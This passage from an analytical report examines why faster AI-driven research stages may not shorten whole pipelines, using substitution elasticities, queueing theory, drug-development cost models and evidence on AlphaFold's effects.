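The same mechanism could apply to research. A laboratory test between two computational steps would break the chain, as would a decision that still needs a scientist. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes AI's usefulness as uneven across research, with strong tools for design and weaker help in choosing questions.

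### How replaceable are experiments?

Much of the disagreement about automated research is about the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which predicts that AI will speed up technology dramatically, uses an elasticity of one and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of US research spending. Multiplying thinking by 100 while holding everything else fixed then gives 25 times as much research input. The same change gives 11 times as much at an elasticity of 0.75, and only 3.26 times as much at 0.5, where even unlimited thinking would give no more than 3.33 times.

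The most direct estimate for research comes from *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023), which used US data from 1968 to 2019 and measured output by patent applications. It found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research labour and research capital. Growiec and colleagues also concluded that research capital had become scarce, not that ideas had become harder to find. But labour and capital do not correspond neatly to thinking and experiment, because technicians who run experiments count as labour and a computer that models molecules counts as capital.

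Some evidence suggests a lower elasticity. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, found that a team's less-cited members predicted its impact better than its stars did, and that this impact was typically close to a harmonic average of the members' records. That corresponds to an elasticity of about one half, though between colleagues rather than stages of research. For the wider economy, Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers substituted easily for other inputs, their share should have risen.

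People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that this is because someone still has to decide what to calculate. This is good evidence that faster arithmetic doesn't easily substitute for human decisions, but weaker evidence about AI that can also make some of those decisions. In AI research itself, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds anything from strong substitution between researchers and computing power to almost none, depending on the model used for the estimate.

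The elasticity may also be higher in the long run, because people can redirect their efforts to the weak stage. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital and labour become easier to substitute once firms can change which tasks machines do. Coey (2025) argues that a large gap in productivity gives people a strong incentive to invent substitutes for whatever the slow sector produces. In research, such a substitute might be a computer model good enough to replace an animal test.

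*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models one way this could happen in the general economy. AI learns a task from data people generate by doing it. When tasks are strong complements, firms put more resources into the lagging ones, which produces more data about them and eventually lets AI take them over. In the model, machines end up doing nearly everything, but the last tasks take a very long time to automate.

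Moving money to the weak stage does little to shorten a project if that stage is slow regardless of resources, like the fatigue tests on the landing-gear steel.

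## Can a faster early stage make the whole pipeline slower?

A faster early stage can slow down the whole pipeline if it sends more work to a later stage that is already busy. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes that the stages nobody speeds up take as long as before. Those stages can take much longer if projects have to queue for them.

### Why queues form before a laboratory is full

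Suppose that a laboratory tests candidates one at a time and can handle ten a month, so an average test takes about three days. Candidates arrive at random, and some tests run much longer than others. Queueing theory then gives these long-run averages, where the time in the laboratory includes both the wait and the test:

| Arrivals a month | Utilisation | Time in the laboratory | Candidates there |
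|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 months | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months | 19 |
| 12 | Overloaded | Keeps growing | Grows by 2 a month |

When arrivals go from 8 to 9.5 a month, the laboratory finishes 19% more tests, but each candidate spends four times as long there.

The last column follows from Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

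projects in progress = arrival rate × cycle time

If eight candidates arrive each month and each stays half a month, the laboratory holds four on average. The law holds for any stage or pipeline whose workload is stable over the long run, however irregular the arrivals. The website OpEx Learning applies it to product development, where the items in progress might be projects, software tests or repair orders. A manager can also use it to calculate how long projects take. If a department has 40 projects open and finishes ten a year, each one takes four years on average.

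The wait rises so steeply because a laboratory can clear a backlog only with its spare capacity. Suppose a run of slow tests leaves five extra candidates waiting. If 8 new candidates arrive each month, the laboratory can test two extra a month and clears the backlog in two and a half months. If 9.5 arrive, it can test only one extra every two months, so clearing the backlog takes ten months, and another slow run may well come before then.

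Kingman's approximation, which the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, estimates the average wait before a test starts:

wait ≈ u/(1 − u) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × t

Here u is the utilisation and t is the average length of a test. cₐ is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its mean, and cₛ is the same ratio for the length of tests. Both measure irregularity, with zero meaning perfectly regular, and the example uses 1 for each. The first factor, u/(1 − u), is 4 at 80% utilisation, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. At 80%, the wait is 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 months, and the test itself adds the other 0.1. If arrivals and tests were both perfectly regular, there would be no wait until the laboratory reached full capacity.

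Suppose a design stage comes before the laboratory. If design takes two months and the designers send 8 candidates a month, each candidate takes two and a half months in all. If the designers cut the design time to one month but also start sending 9.5 candidates a month, each candidate takes three months in all, because its time in the laboratory rises from half a month to two months. If they had kept sending 8 a month, the total would have fallen to one and a half months.

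If the early stage sends 12 candidates a month, the laboratory still tests only 10. After a year, about 24 candidates are waiting, and a new one waits more than two months. After five years, the wait is about a year.

### Work and waiting in development departments

Real projects can spend most of their time in queues. In *Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders*, Loch and Terwiesch (1999) studied design changes to the climate-control system in a large vehicle project. The work on one change usually took no more than two weeks, but the whole process could take months and occasionally more than a year. They cite a finding from aircraft manufacturing that useful work filled only 8.5% of the time a change took.

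To explain the delay, Loch and Terwiesch built a simplified model in which each change needed about five hours of work but took 56 hours to get through. An engineer who ran computer simulations was busy 92.5% of the time, and that step took 25 of the 56 hours. The engineer also prepared files, which the designers could do themselves. Moving that task to the designers cut the share of time the engineer was busy to 80% and raised theirs from 50% to 62.5%. The two steps together then took 12 hours instead of 28, without any new staff.

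Irregular arrivals caused delays even where people had plenty of spare time. The project manager approved changes at a weekly meeting, so about 20 orders reached the purchasing department at once. Purchasing was busy only 37.5% of the time, yet an order took an average of eight hours to get through the department instead of one hour. An AI system that delivers its candidates in large batches could delay a laboratory in the same way.

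Krupka's *Time as a Primary System Metric* describes a factory whose manager wanted a second expensive machine because the queue for the first had grown unbearably long. The worker who brought parts to the machine had been moving them in large batches to save himself trips. Changing his schedule saved the factory from spending another $1 million.

Adler, Mandelbaum and colleagues (1995), in *From Project to Process Management*, applied queueing theory to a manufacturer's whole product development organisation. They treated engineers and technicians as workstations and projects as jobs that moved between them, whereas most planning tools treated each project as if it had its staff to itself. They used spreadsheets to split each project's time into time being worked on and time spent waiting.

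The researchers got their data partly from interviews with the company's staff and checked their simulation against the company's actual performance. Rework was a large part of the load. According to Loch (1998), in *Operations Management and Reengineering*, the company had to repeat prototyping in 75% of cases, and both scale-up and prototyping in 60%. Each repeat adds another job to the queue, so departments can be overloaded even when few new projects start.

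Adler and colleagues simulated different ways of running the organisation, then recommended that the company train technicians to take over some work from the engineers, who were the bottleneck. They also recommended that it limit the number of projects under way, stop rushing favoured projects through at the expense of others, and track how long projects take.

Narahari, Viswanadham and Kumar (1999), in *Lead Time Modeling and Acceleration of Product Design and Development*, used a simpler model based on the same company's data to estimate how much time such changes might save. With a new project every 12 weeks, one stage was busy 92% of the time and another 44%, and the average project took 157 weeks. Moving some staff to the busier stage cut this to 78 weeks. In a separate calculation, allowing only five projects at a time cut the average from 100 weeks to 71 for the same yearly output.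 These are model results, and Narahari and colleagues did not intend the model to be an exact copy of the company.

The saving from a limit is also smaller than it appears, because the 71 weeks leave out the time a project waits for permission to start. Anavi-Isakow and Golany (2002), in *Managing multi-project environments through constant work-in-process*, counted that time in their own simulations. A moderate limit left the total time about the same, and a very tight one made it much longer. Even so, a project on a waiting list costs little, and managers can change the order of the list. A limit may also save time that the simulations could not capture, because each department in the model did one task at a time, whereas real engineers with too many projects lose time whenever they switch between them.

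### When the bottleneck moves

Speeding up the slowest stage usually makes another stage the bottleneck. Suppose the laboratory tests ten candidates a month and passes two, which go to a pilot plant that can handle three. A second laboratory would double the number that pass to four, but the pilot plant could take only three of them, so output would rise by half instead of doubling.

Technion's *Why Queues?* (2002), a set of lecture slides by Mandelbaum, gives a larger example, a model of an electricity company's construction projects. If every task took exactly its average time and staff were always free, a project would take 250 weeks. Random variation in the tasks raises the average to 338 weeks, because a step that needs several inputs has to wait for the last one. Competition between projects for the same staff raises it to 485. Relieving the electrical department cuts the average to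 394 weeks, while relieving civil engineering cuts it only to 458. Even unlimited staff in every department would only bring it down to 338. To go lower, the company has to change the work itself. In the model, standard designs and a quicker way of finding sites cut the average to 189 weeks.

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who turned to factory management, built his theory of constraints around the bottleneck. Managers first find the slowest stage and make sure it wastes no time. They then pace every other stage to match it, and keep a small stock of work in front of it so it never runs out of work. If they still need more output, they pay for more capacity at that stage, then look for the next bottleneck.

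Goldratt's advice leaves people at the other stages with spare time. Designers who could send the laboratory 12 candidates a month would send only ten, one each time the laboratory finished a test. The other two would only have joined the queue, so holding them back is less wasteful than it may look. The designers could spend the time checking their designs or preparing samples for the laboratory.

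### Cheap ideas and scarce laboratory time

AI may soon produce hypotheses faster than many laboratories can test them. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that as the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the bottleneck becomes the money, equipment and materials needed to test it. They warn that unless research organisations change how they handle the extra ideas, automation will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

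One of their examples is crop breeding. AI has made it easier to predict from a plant's genes which varieties will do well, but breeders still have to grow them in several climates for at least a season. Another is medicine, where better AI could even make testing harder. If it finds treatments that each suit a narrow group of patients, their trials have to recruit from smaller pools.

Some of the extra ideas may also be repeats. Companies keep many failed experiments secret, so an AI system trained only on public data may propose them again. If many laboratories use similar systems, those systems may all propose the same ideas.

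Tomašev and colleagues argue this case without figures for how long laboratories' queues are or whether AI has lengthened them. They also accept that testing capacity can grow. Sequencing a human genome now costs several orders of magnitude less than it once did, and robotic laboratories and contract research companies could take on more testing. They claim that capacity will not keep up without major investment, which is plausible for field trials and particle accelerators but less clear for routine chemistry.

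### Choosing what to test

A laboratory does not have to accept every candidate. Tomašev and colleagues recommend ranking ideas by what a test would reveal, its cost, its feasibility and its value to society. They would check ideas on a computer first, then in small experiments, and only then at full scale. If the ranking is good, the laboratory can get more successes from the same number of tests, and the queue does not have to grow.

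Suppose the laboratory tests eight designs a month, of which 10% pass. AI then increases the number of designs to 80 a month, and a computer screen approves half of the designs that would pass and 5% of those that would fail:

| Designs a month | Share that would pass | How the laboratory picks eight | Passes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | Tests them all | 0.8 |
| 80 | 10% | At random | 0.8 |
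| 80 | 10% | With the screen | 4 |
| 80 | 1.9% | With the screen | 0.8 |

In the third row, the laboratory gets five times as many successes while each design still spends half a month there. In the last row, the 72 extra designs are much worse than the original eight, with only a 1% chance of passing, and they cancel out the benefit of the screen. So the gain depends on both the quality of the extra designs and the accuracy of the screen. The screen also has to work on the new designs, which may be unlike any the laboratory has tested. Most of the computer measures in the aptamer project were poor at this.

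The laboratory also has to turn candidates away. If it responds to the extra designs by raising its intake from 8 to 9.5 a month, each design spends four times as long there. If the share that pass also fell from 10% to below 8.4%, the laboratory would get fewer successes than before, and later. If a good screen instead doubled the share that pass to 20%, the laboratory could test only four designs a month, get as many successes as before, and cut the time each design spends there from about 15 days to five.

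Screening can create its own queue when it needs slow calculations or expert judgment. In Loch and Terwiesch's example, the bottleneck was the engineer who ran the computer simulations. The stages after the laboratory also need enough capacity. Four passes a month would overload a pilot plant that can handle three, and the backlog would grow there instead.

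## Where do the time and money go in developing a drug?

Economists and drug companies have measured the drug pipeline in unusual detail, which makes it possible to try the arithmetic of ceilings and success rates on real figures. Researchers first choose a target, such as a protein linked to the disease, and look for evidence that acting on it would help patients. The usual route from there, much as Jackson, Racz and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, has eight stages:

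- **Target-to-hit:** Researchers set up a laboratory test for the target and screen large collections of compounds for "hits" that act on it.
- **Hit-to-lead:** Chemists make variants of the hits and choose the most promising ones, called leads.
- **Lead optimisation:** Chemists keep modifying the leads until one is potent enough, and seems safe enough, to become a drug candidate.
- **Preclinical:** Researchers test the candidate in cells and animals, then ask a regulator for permission to test it in people.
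- **Phase I:** Doctors give single and then rising doses to up to about 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety.
- **Phase II:** Up to a few hundred patients take the drug, to see whether it works and at what dose.
- **Phase III:** Often thousands of patients take part in trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
- **Submission:** The company sends its results to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug.

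### What one new drug takes

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published *How to Improve R&D Productivity*, which contains a much-used model of these stages. (*Simulating the drug discovery pipeline*, for instance, takes its early success rates from it.) The model combines industry benchmarks with Lilly's own data to estimate what a large company must do to launch one drug. Costs are in millions of dollars:

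| Stage | Success rate | Projects per launch | Cost per project | Years | Cost per launch | With cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-to-hit | 80% | 24.3 | 1 | 1.0 | 24 | 94 |
| Hit-to-lead | 75% | 19.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 49 | 166 |
| Lead optimisation | 85% | 14.6 | 10 | 2.0 | 146 | 414 |
| Preclinical | 69% | 12.4 | 5 | 1.0 | 62 | 150 |
| Phase I | 54% | 8.6 | 15 | 1.5 | 128 | 273 |
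| Phase II | 34% | 4.6 | 40 | 2.5 | 185 | 319 |
| Phase III | 70% | 1.6 | 150 | 2.5 | 235 | 314 |
| Submission | 91% | 1.1 | 40 | 1.5 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 4.1% | | | 13.5 | 873 | 1,778 |

The clock starts once the company has a target, and the costs leave out the exploratory research that goes into finding one.

A Phase III project costs 150 times as much as a target-to-hit project. Per launch, Phase III costs only about ten times as much, because the company has to start 24 target-to-hit projects for every drug that reaches the market. The ratio falls to just over three when the cost of capital is included, which Paul and colleagues set at 11% a year. At that rate, a dollar spent halfway through target-to-hit, 13 years before launch, has cost the company $3.88 by launch, compared with $1.33 for a dollar spent halfway through Phase III.

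These two effects make early research a bigger share of the cost than the price of each project suggests. The three discovery stages, from target-to-hit to lead optimisation, take 33% of the time and 25% of the out-of-pocket spending, but 38% of the full cost once the cost of capital is included. Lead optimisation accounts for most of that 38%. Target-to-hit takes 7% of the time and 5% of the full cost.

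DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) surveyed real projects in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* and estimated that work before human trials accounts for 31% of out-of-pocket spending and 43% of the cost when the cost of capital is included. These shares are close to those in Paul's model, where discovery and preclinical work together account for 32% and 46%.

### Where drugs fail

In newer studies, Phase II still has the lowest success rate. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* calls it the "killing ground" for new drugs, citing an industry analysis of 7,455 programmes between 2006 and 2015. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) gives failure rates for cancer drugs for 2017 to 2025. The table also includes rates from a study by Wong and colleagues, which Wouters,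 McKee and Luyten used to estimate costs in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*.

| Success rates | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III to approval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's model | 54% | 34% | 64% | 12% |
| DiMasi and colleagues, drugs first tested in people 1995–2007 | 60% | 35% | 56% | 12% |
| Industry analysis, 2006–2015 | 63% | 31% | 50% | 10% |
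| Wong and colleagues | 66% | 36% | 59% | 14% |
| Cancer drugs, 2017–2025 | 35% | 21% | 56% | 4% |

At the success rates for cancer drugs, a company has to put about 24 drugs into Phase I for each approval, compared with about nine in Paul's model.

The model's success rate for the step just before human trials may be too high. Its rates multiply to an 8.1% chance that a drug gets from the start of preclinical work to the market, but *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites a 2014 industry figure of 4.9% from the first toxicity test to the market.

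It is unclear whether the odds are improving. In *The endless frontier*, Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020) followed more than 50,000 projects and found that failure rates fell after 2010 but stayed above 1990s levels. The change in Phase III was not statistically significant. They counted a project as a failure if it took more than four years to reach the next phase, so some of the improvement could reflect faster projects rather than better drugs.

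Companies also seem to be abandoning bad drugs sooner. In DiMasi's sample, 46% of the drugs that failed in human trials did so in Phase I, up from 37% in the team's previous study. A drug that fails in Phase I has cost much less than one that fails in Phase III.

### What a faster or better stage would save

Paul's table makes it possible to change one stage at a time and recalculate the rest. For the faster stages, the saving depends on whether the company also spends less on them, so the table below gives both versions for the early ones:

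| Change | Years | Cost per launch | With cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | $873 million | $1,778 million |
| Target-to-hit takes no time | 12.5 | $873 million | $1,774 million |
| Target-to-hit takes no time and costs nothing | 12.5 | $849 million | $1,684 million |
| Discovery takes half the time | 11.25 | $873 million | $1,717 million |
| Discovery takes half the time and half the money | 11.25 | $764 million | $1,411 million |
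| Phase II success rises from 34% to 44% | 13.5 | $738 million | $1,456 million |
| Phase III takes a year less | 12.5 | $873 million | $1,622 million |

If the target-to-hit stage took no time, a drug would reach the market a year sooner, a 1.08-fold speed-up. This would save almost no money unless the stage also became cheaper, and even if the stage were free, the full cost would fall by only 5%.

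Halving the time for all of discovery would do more, saving two and a quarter years. Halving both the time and the spending would cut the full cost by 21%. Even if discovery were instantaneous and free, developing a drug would still take nine years and have a full cost of about $1.1 billion.

With a better success rate in Phase II, the company would need to start only 19 target-to-hit projects per launch instead of 24. It would save money at every stage up to and including Phase II, and the full cost would fall by 18%. If the company kept starting as many projects as before, it would launch 29% more drugs. In either case, no particular drug would reach the market sooner.

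Raising the Phase I success rate by ten percentage points would save only about half as much, $172 million instead of $322 million. Phase I already has a higher success rate, so ten points are a smaller relative gain, and a failure there wastes less money. This matters for AI because AI-enabled programmes at small companies have so far beaten comparable ones in Phase I but only matched them in Phase II, according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026).

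As the last row of the table shows, cutting a year from Phase III saves $156 million in capital costs, more than 30 times as much as cutting the first year of the project. By Phase III, the company has already paid for dozens of failed projects as well as the surviving drug, and shortening the trial lets it recover all that money a year sooner, whereas at the start it has spent almost nothing. These figures exclude the value of an extra year of sales, which would be the same whichever stage was shortened.

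### Why cost estimates differ

Published estimates of the total cost vary widely. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, found a range from $944 million to $2,826 million per drug, with clinical development making up 50% to 58%. The figures below are means, in 2013 dollars for DiMasi and colleagues and 2018 dollars for the other two:

| | DiMasi and colleagues | Wouters and colleagues | Sertkaya and colleagues |
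|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 106, from 10 mostly large companies | 63, from 47 mostly smaller companies | Average new drug for the US market, 2000–2018 |
| Data | Confidential survey | Companies' public accounts | Public and proprietary sources |
| One drug, no failures | $339 million (trials only) | $374 million | $173 million |
| With failures | $1,395 million | $1,032 million | $516 million |
| With failures and capital | $2,558 million | $1,559 million | $879 million |

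(The abstract of DiMasi's paper gives the last figure as $2,588 million, but the paper's own components add up to $2,558 million.)

The studies looked at different drugs. DiMasi and colleagues surveyed companies that had developed their drugs themselves, and outsiders can't check the answers. DiMasi's research centre also gets part of its funding from drug companies. Wouters and colleagues used public accounts, but only 18% of the drugs approved between 2009 and 2018 had usable figures. Large companies often report one total for all their research, so smaller companies, which may run leaner operations, dominate the sample.

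The assumed failure rate also makes a large difference to the estimated cost. Wouters and colleagues assumed that 13.8% of drugs entering Phase I win approval. When they used the industry analysis's 9.6% instead, along with its rates for later phases, their mean estimate rose from $1,559 million to $2,060 million.

Spending before human trials is even harder to measure, because a company may work on a target for years before it has a particular drug to assign the costs to. DiMasi and colleagues estimated this spending from companies' total research budgets, while Wouters and colleagues counted what companies had reported for each drug. For the 19 drugs where Wouters and colleagues could see early spending directly, it was typically about 10% of the full cost, compared with 43% in DiMasi's estimate.

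Wouters and colleagues tested how much this mattered by applying DiMasi's percentage to all 63 of their drugs. Their mean rose to $2.601 billion, closing most of the gap with DiMasi's estimate of about $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars. This adjustment probably counts some spending twice, because when a company bought a drug partway through development, the price already covered the early work. With those drugs left out of the adjustment, the mean was $2.123 billion. The part of the cost that faster discovery could reduce is therefore very uncertain.

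The cost of capital depends on the interest rate as well as the timing. DiMasi and Wouters both used 10.5% a year. At 7%, Wouters's mean would be $1,352 million. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, which covers 38 drugs approved in 2019, uses 8.1%.

Sertkaya and colleagues report the lowest figures at every step. For cancer drugs, Singhera and colleagues estimate that including failures raises the cost sevenfold, from $85 million to $595 million, and that adding the cost of capital brings the total to $1.2 billion.

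Wouters's estimates of the cost of developing a single drug range from $143 million for Mytesi, a treatment for diarrhoea, to $7.4 billion for Dupixent, which treats eczema and asthma. A few very expensive drugs raise the mean above the median, which is $1,142 million. Many articles still quote $985 million, which was the median before a correction in 2022.

Despite these disagreements, costs have clearly risen. DiMasi and colleagues found that the full cost per drug had grown 8.5% a year after inflation since their previous study. One reason is that the chance of approval for a drug entering trials had fallen from 21.5% to 11.8%. The rising cost is in line with Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per research dollar.

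### Where ten years of trials go

In Paul's model, a drug takes eight years to get from the start of Phase I to launch. DiMasi and colleagues measured almost the same time, 96.8 months from the first human test to approval, including 16 months of regulatory review. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median for 2025 at ten years. The studies cover different drugs and use different methods, so development may not have slowed by the full two years.

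Finding patients takes much of the time. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. Cancer trials enrol more slowly than others, and IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) reports that they made up 38% of the trials companies started in 2025. A third of those cancer trials tested newer treatments, such as cell therapies, which often need specialised hospitals and particular kinds of patients.

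Cancer trials enrolled a little faster in 2025 than in 2024. Overall enrollment time still rose because, as the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* explains, cancer trials made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling. Part of the increase comes from a change in what companies are testing.

Drugs also spend many months between trials while companies analyse results, decide whether to continue and prepare the next trial. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* put these gaps at 17 months per programme in 2024, down from a pandemic peak of 32 months in 2022. The gaps grew by three months in 2025, which would bring them to about 20 months.

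These figures allow a rough split of the ten years. Suppose that a drug goes through three trials, one after another, that each takes 16.3 months to enrol, and that review takes the 16 months that DiMasi and colleagues measured:

| | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling patients | 49 | 41% |
| Gaps between trials | 20 | 17% |
| Regulatory review | 16 | 13% |
| Everything else | 35 | 29% |

"Everything else" covers setting up the trials, treating and following patients after the last one has enrolled, and analysing the results. The split is only illustrative, because medians from different sets of trials cannot strictly be added together and many drugs go through more than three trials. In DiMasi's data, companies also often began one phase before finishing the previous one, so the three phases took 81 months of calendar time although their lengths add up to 116 months.

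Halving the gaps would save about ten months, nearly as much time as would be saved if the target-to-hit stage were instantaneous. It would reduce capital costs far more, because the gaps come after the company has paid for discovery.

IQVIA sells clinical trial services, including help with enrolment, so it has a commercial interest in describing these delays as fixable. In the Applied Clinical Trials article, an IQVIA executive writes that clinical productivity improved in 2025, but the IQVIA Institute's own summary of the same report says that earlier improvement in productivity "was not sustained".

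If trials and review do take ten years, and the earlier stages still take 5.5 years as in Paul's model, a drug now takes 15.5 years from target to launch. Discovery's share of that time falls from 33% to 29%, and instantaneous discovery could make the whole pipeline at most 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.5.

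## Why has AlphaFold not visibly shortened drug development?

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, quickly made one early task in drug research almost free. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that link up to form it. Chemists use such shapes to look for places where a drug could bind. Biologists worldwide now use AlphaFold, but there is no clear sign yet that drugs reach patients sooner.

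### What AlphaFold replaced

Finding a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have published about 130,000 different structures this way, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

Computational biologists tried for decades to predict structures instead. In a contest held every two years, they predict structures that other researchers have solved but not yet released. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their true positions, and the judges treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Through 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

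In July 2021 DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, along with 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, introduced in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs.

*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's own account of the system's first five years, estimates that solving those 200 million structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. That total covers every protein, but a drug project usually needs the structure of only one, so it can save at most the year or so that structure would have taken.

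### What changed in laboratories

Hassabis and colleagues report that more than 3 million researchers have used the AlphaFold database and that more than 35,000 papers cite AlphaFold. They also cite an independent evaluation, *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), published by the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. DeepMind supported the work, but the lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

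Ampudia Vicente and Richardson analysed 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. They followed the chain of citations outwards from three core AlphaFold papers and compared the linked papers and researchers with ordinary structural biology. They made the same comparison for other recent advances, including rival AI methods, to check whether any new method would have had the same effect. They also matched researchers on their records from before they took up the new methods.

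| Outcome | AlphaFold 2, compared with ordinary structural biology | Other recent advances |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45–49% more | Smaller increase |
| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more | Mostly similar |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a paper | About double | About half the increase, for other AI and prediction methods |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a researcher's work | No clear difference | No clear difference |
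| Chance of a patent citation | 23–34% higher | Similar |

The Innovation Growth Lab describes the effect on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed". DeepMind's summary, by Hassabis and colleagues, is more positive. They write that AlphaFold's users submit over 40% more "novel" experimental structures, but the 45–49% figure covers all experimental structures. The new structures do tend to be less like known ones, but that is a separate finding. Hassabis and colleagues also write that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research is about disease. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson counted papers with disease terms in a medical index and found 9% among papers that cite AlphaFold directly and 15% among those linked indirectly, compared with about 24% for structural biology in general.

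The 45–49% figure is also hard to reconcile with the total number of structures. Hill and Stein counted all experimental structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024, excluding near-duplicates, and found almost no change after AlphaFold's release. One likely reason is that busy laboratories adopted it first. Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot rule out this kind of selection. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also warn that a citation is evidence of contact with AlphaFold, but not necessarily of regular use.

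AlphaFold seems to help with part of the experimental work. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them, and work out which structure would produce the resulting pattern. The last step is much easier with a similar structure as a template. Among proteins with no known relative, the share solved with a template rose by 21 percentage points from just under half, and many of the templates were AlphaFold predictions. But researchers still have to grow the crystals, so by Amdahl's law, speeding up the last step can save only part of the total time.

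### Did the effect reach drug discovery?

Hill and Stein studied later stages of the pipeline using about 547,000 proteins from a database curated for biological relevance. They compared two groups. About 8% of the proteins already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out, so the predictions added little for them. The other 92% had no experimental structure and gained a predicted one.

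Papers about the second group increased by 16–25% relative to the first, even after Hill and Stein excluded papers that only reported structures. By 2024 the increase was 35–40%. In one case, AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known zebrafish protein, Tmem81, helped biologists guess how sperm recognise an egg, and they then confirmed the guess with experiments.

Hill and Stein found no such increase in tests of whether potential drugs bind to the newly predicted proteins, an early step in drug discovery. Their estimate is a 2% increase, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so they can't rule out an effect as large as the average one on basic research. Their data may also miss many tests, because they come mainly from published studies and drug companies keep much of this testing private.

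### Why a quick structure may save little

Determining a target protein's structure was seldom the slow step in drug development. In Paul's model of the drug pipeline, a company starts about 24 projects for each drug it launches. If every project had needed a new $100,000 structure, the structures would have cost $2.4 million, or about 0.3% of the $873 million the company spends per launch. If every project had also waited a year for its structure, removing the wait would have cut the pipeline from 14.5 years to 13.5, a 1.07-fold speed-up. Many projects would have saved less, because chemists can screen compounds while others work on the structure.

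The HIV drug saquinavir shows how much work remains once a protein's structure is known. Researchers already knew that HIV needs an enzyme called HIV protease to replicate. Structural biologists published the enzyme's structure in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit it. US regulators approved saquinavir in 1995, six years after the structure was published, even though the AIDS emergency made the process exceptionally quick.

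A predicted shape also leaves out much of what a chemist needs to know. AlphaFold 2 gives a single shape for the protein on its own, as Henderson explains in *AlphaFold in drug discovery*, but many proteins change shape when a drug binds. The predicted details of the binding site are often too inaccurate for chemists to use in deciding which molecules to make. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which around 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position.

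AlphaFold 3 addresses this problem directly by predicting the drug and the protein together. Henderson reports that it does better than older software when the protein barely moves, but does poorly when binding changes the protein's shape a lot. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) cites a test on structures newer than the models' training data, which found that current models of this kind largely reproduce arrangements from their training.

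Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Alphabet founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, has a better successor called IsoDDE. On the proteins and molecules least like its training data, IsoDDE places a small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). It also estimates how tightly the molecule binds. Scientific American reports that the results have impressed outside scientists, but the company has kept the system private.

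Even if researchers could predict binding perfectly, they would still need animal tests and clinical trials to learn whether acting on a protein helps patients and whether the drug damages other organs.

### Did the important proteins already have structures?

AlphaFold added least for the proteins that chemists were already studying most. Hill and Stein's averages imply that the 8% of proteins with experimental structures accounted for about 84% of the published binding measurements from 2017 to 2020. Structural biologists had spent five decades on the proteins that seemed most relevant to disease.

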